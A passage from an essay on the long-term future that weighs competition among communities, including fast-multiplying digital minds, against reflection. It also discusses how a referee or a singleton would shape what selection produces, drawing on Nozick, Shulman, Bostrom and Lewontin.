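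Letting people move to communities they prefer works only if people move faster than communities grow. Suppose community A is so pleasant that nobody leaves, and it grows only through newcomers. Community B is worse. Each year its population grows by 5% through births, and then 2% of its members move to A. B's share of the total population settles at about 58%, even though everyone who moves prefers A. If B's members are digital and multiply by 50% a year, its share settles at about 94%. The rules shared by all communities would therefore have to limit population growth as well as protect the right to leave. They would also need to protect minds that can't use that right, such as workers whose designers made them content to stay.

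People could also reflect first and compete afterwards. They would then start with well-considered rules and a better idea of what they wanted from the competition, which answers the objection that nobody chose the direction. But once competition began, values that put their holders at a disadvantage would again start to become less common, as alignment does in Lo and Zhao's model after restrictions end. To prevent this, the reflection would have to produce a lasting arrangement, such as secure territory for each group.

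Shulman's Eudaimonians could compete first and reflect afterwards, which wouldn't require a worldwide pause or an authority to enforce one. But only the winners would get to reflect, and error correction would have to preserve their values until then. Someone who trusts error correction more than they trust governments should prefer to compete first, though it is hard to be confident in that choice given what we currently know about error correction and governments.

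### Whether a referee's game is still selection

All these mixtures need a referee to enforce limits, protect the right to leave or prevent an early start. One way to tell whether selection still affects the outcome is to imagine the same referee with different competitors. In Nozick's scheme, a different set of communities could lead to a very different world, and the referee would accept it as long as people remained free to leave, so selection decides most of the outcome. Under Bostrom's subsidy for minds that stay conscious and enjoy life, the referee has already decided that such minds should flourish, and selection settles only which of them do best and how they make a living.

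In the extreme case, a referee might change the rules whenever it disliked the leading competitor. Lewontin's three conditions for selection would still hold, but the result would reflect the referee's taste, as a pug's shape reflects its breeders' taste. Crediting selection with a good result would then be misleading, since a foolish referee could have steered the same competitors to a terrible one.

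The more a plan relies on its referee, the more it faces the same difficulties as reflection, because the referee has to know what to reward and can be captured or commit too soon. A referee that intervenes less needs less wisdom, but leaves more of the outcome to whatever happens to win. The rules also have to bind every competitor, which is why Bostrom wants a singleton.
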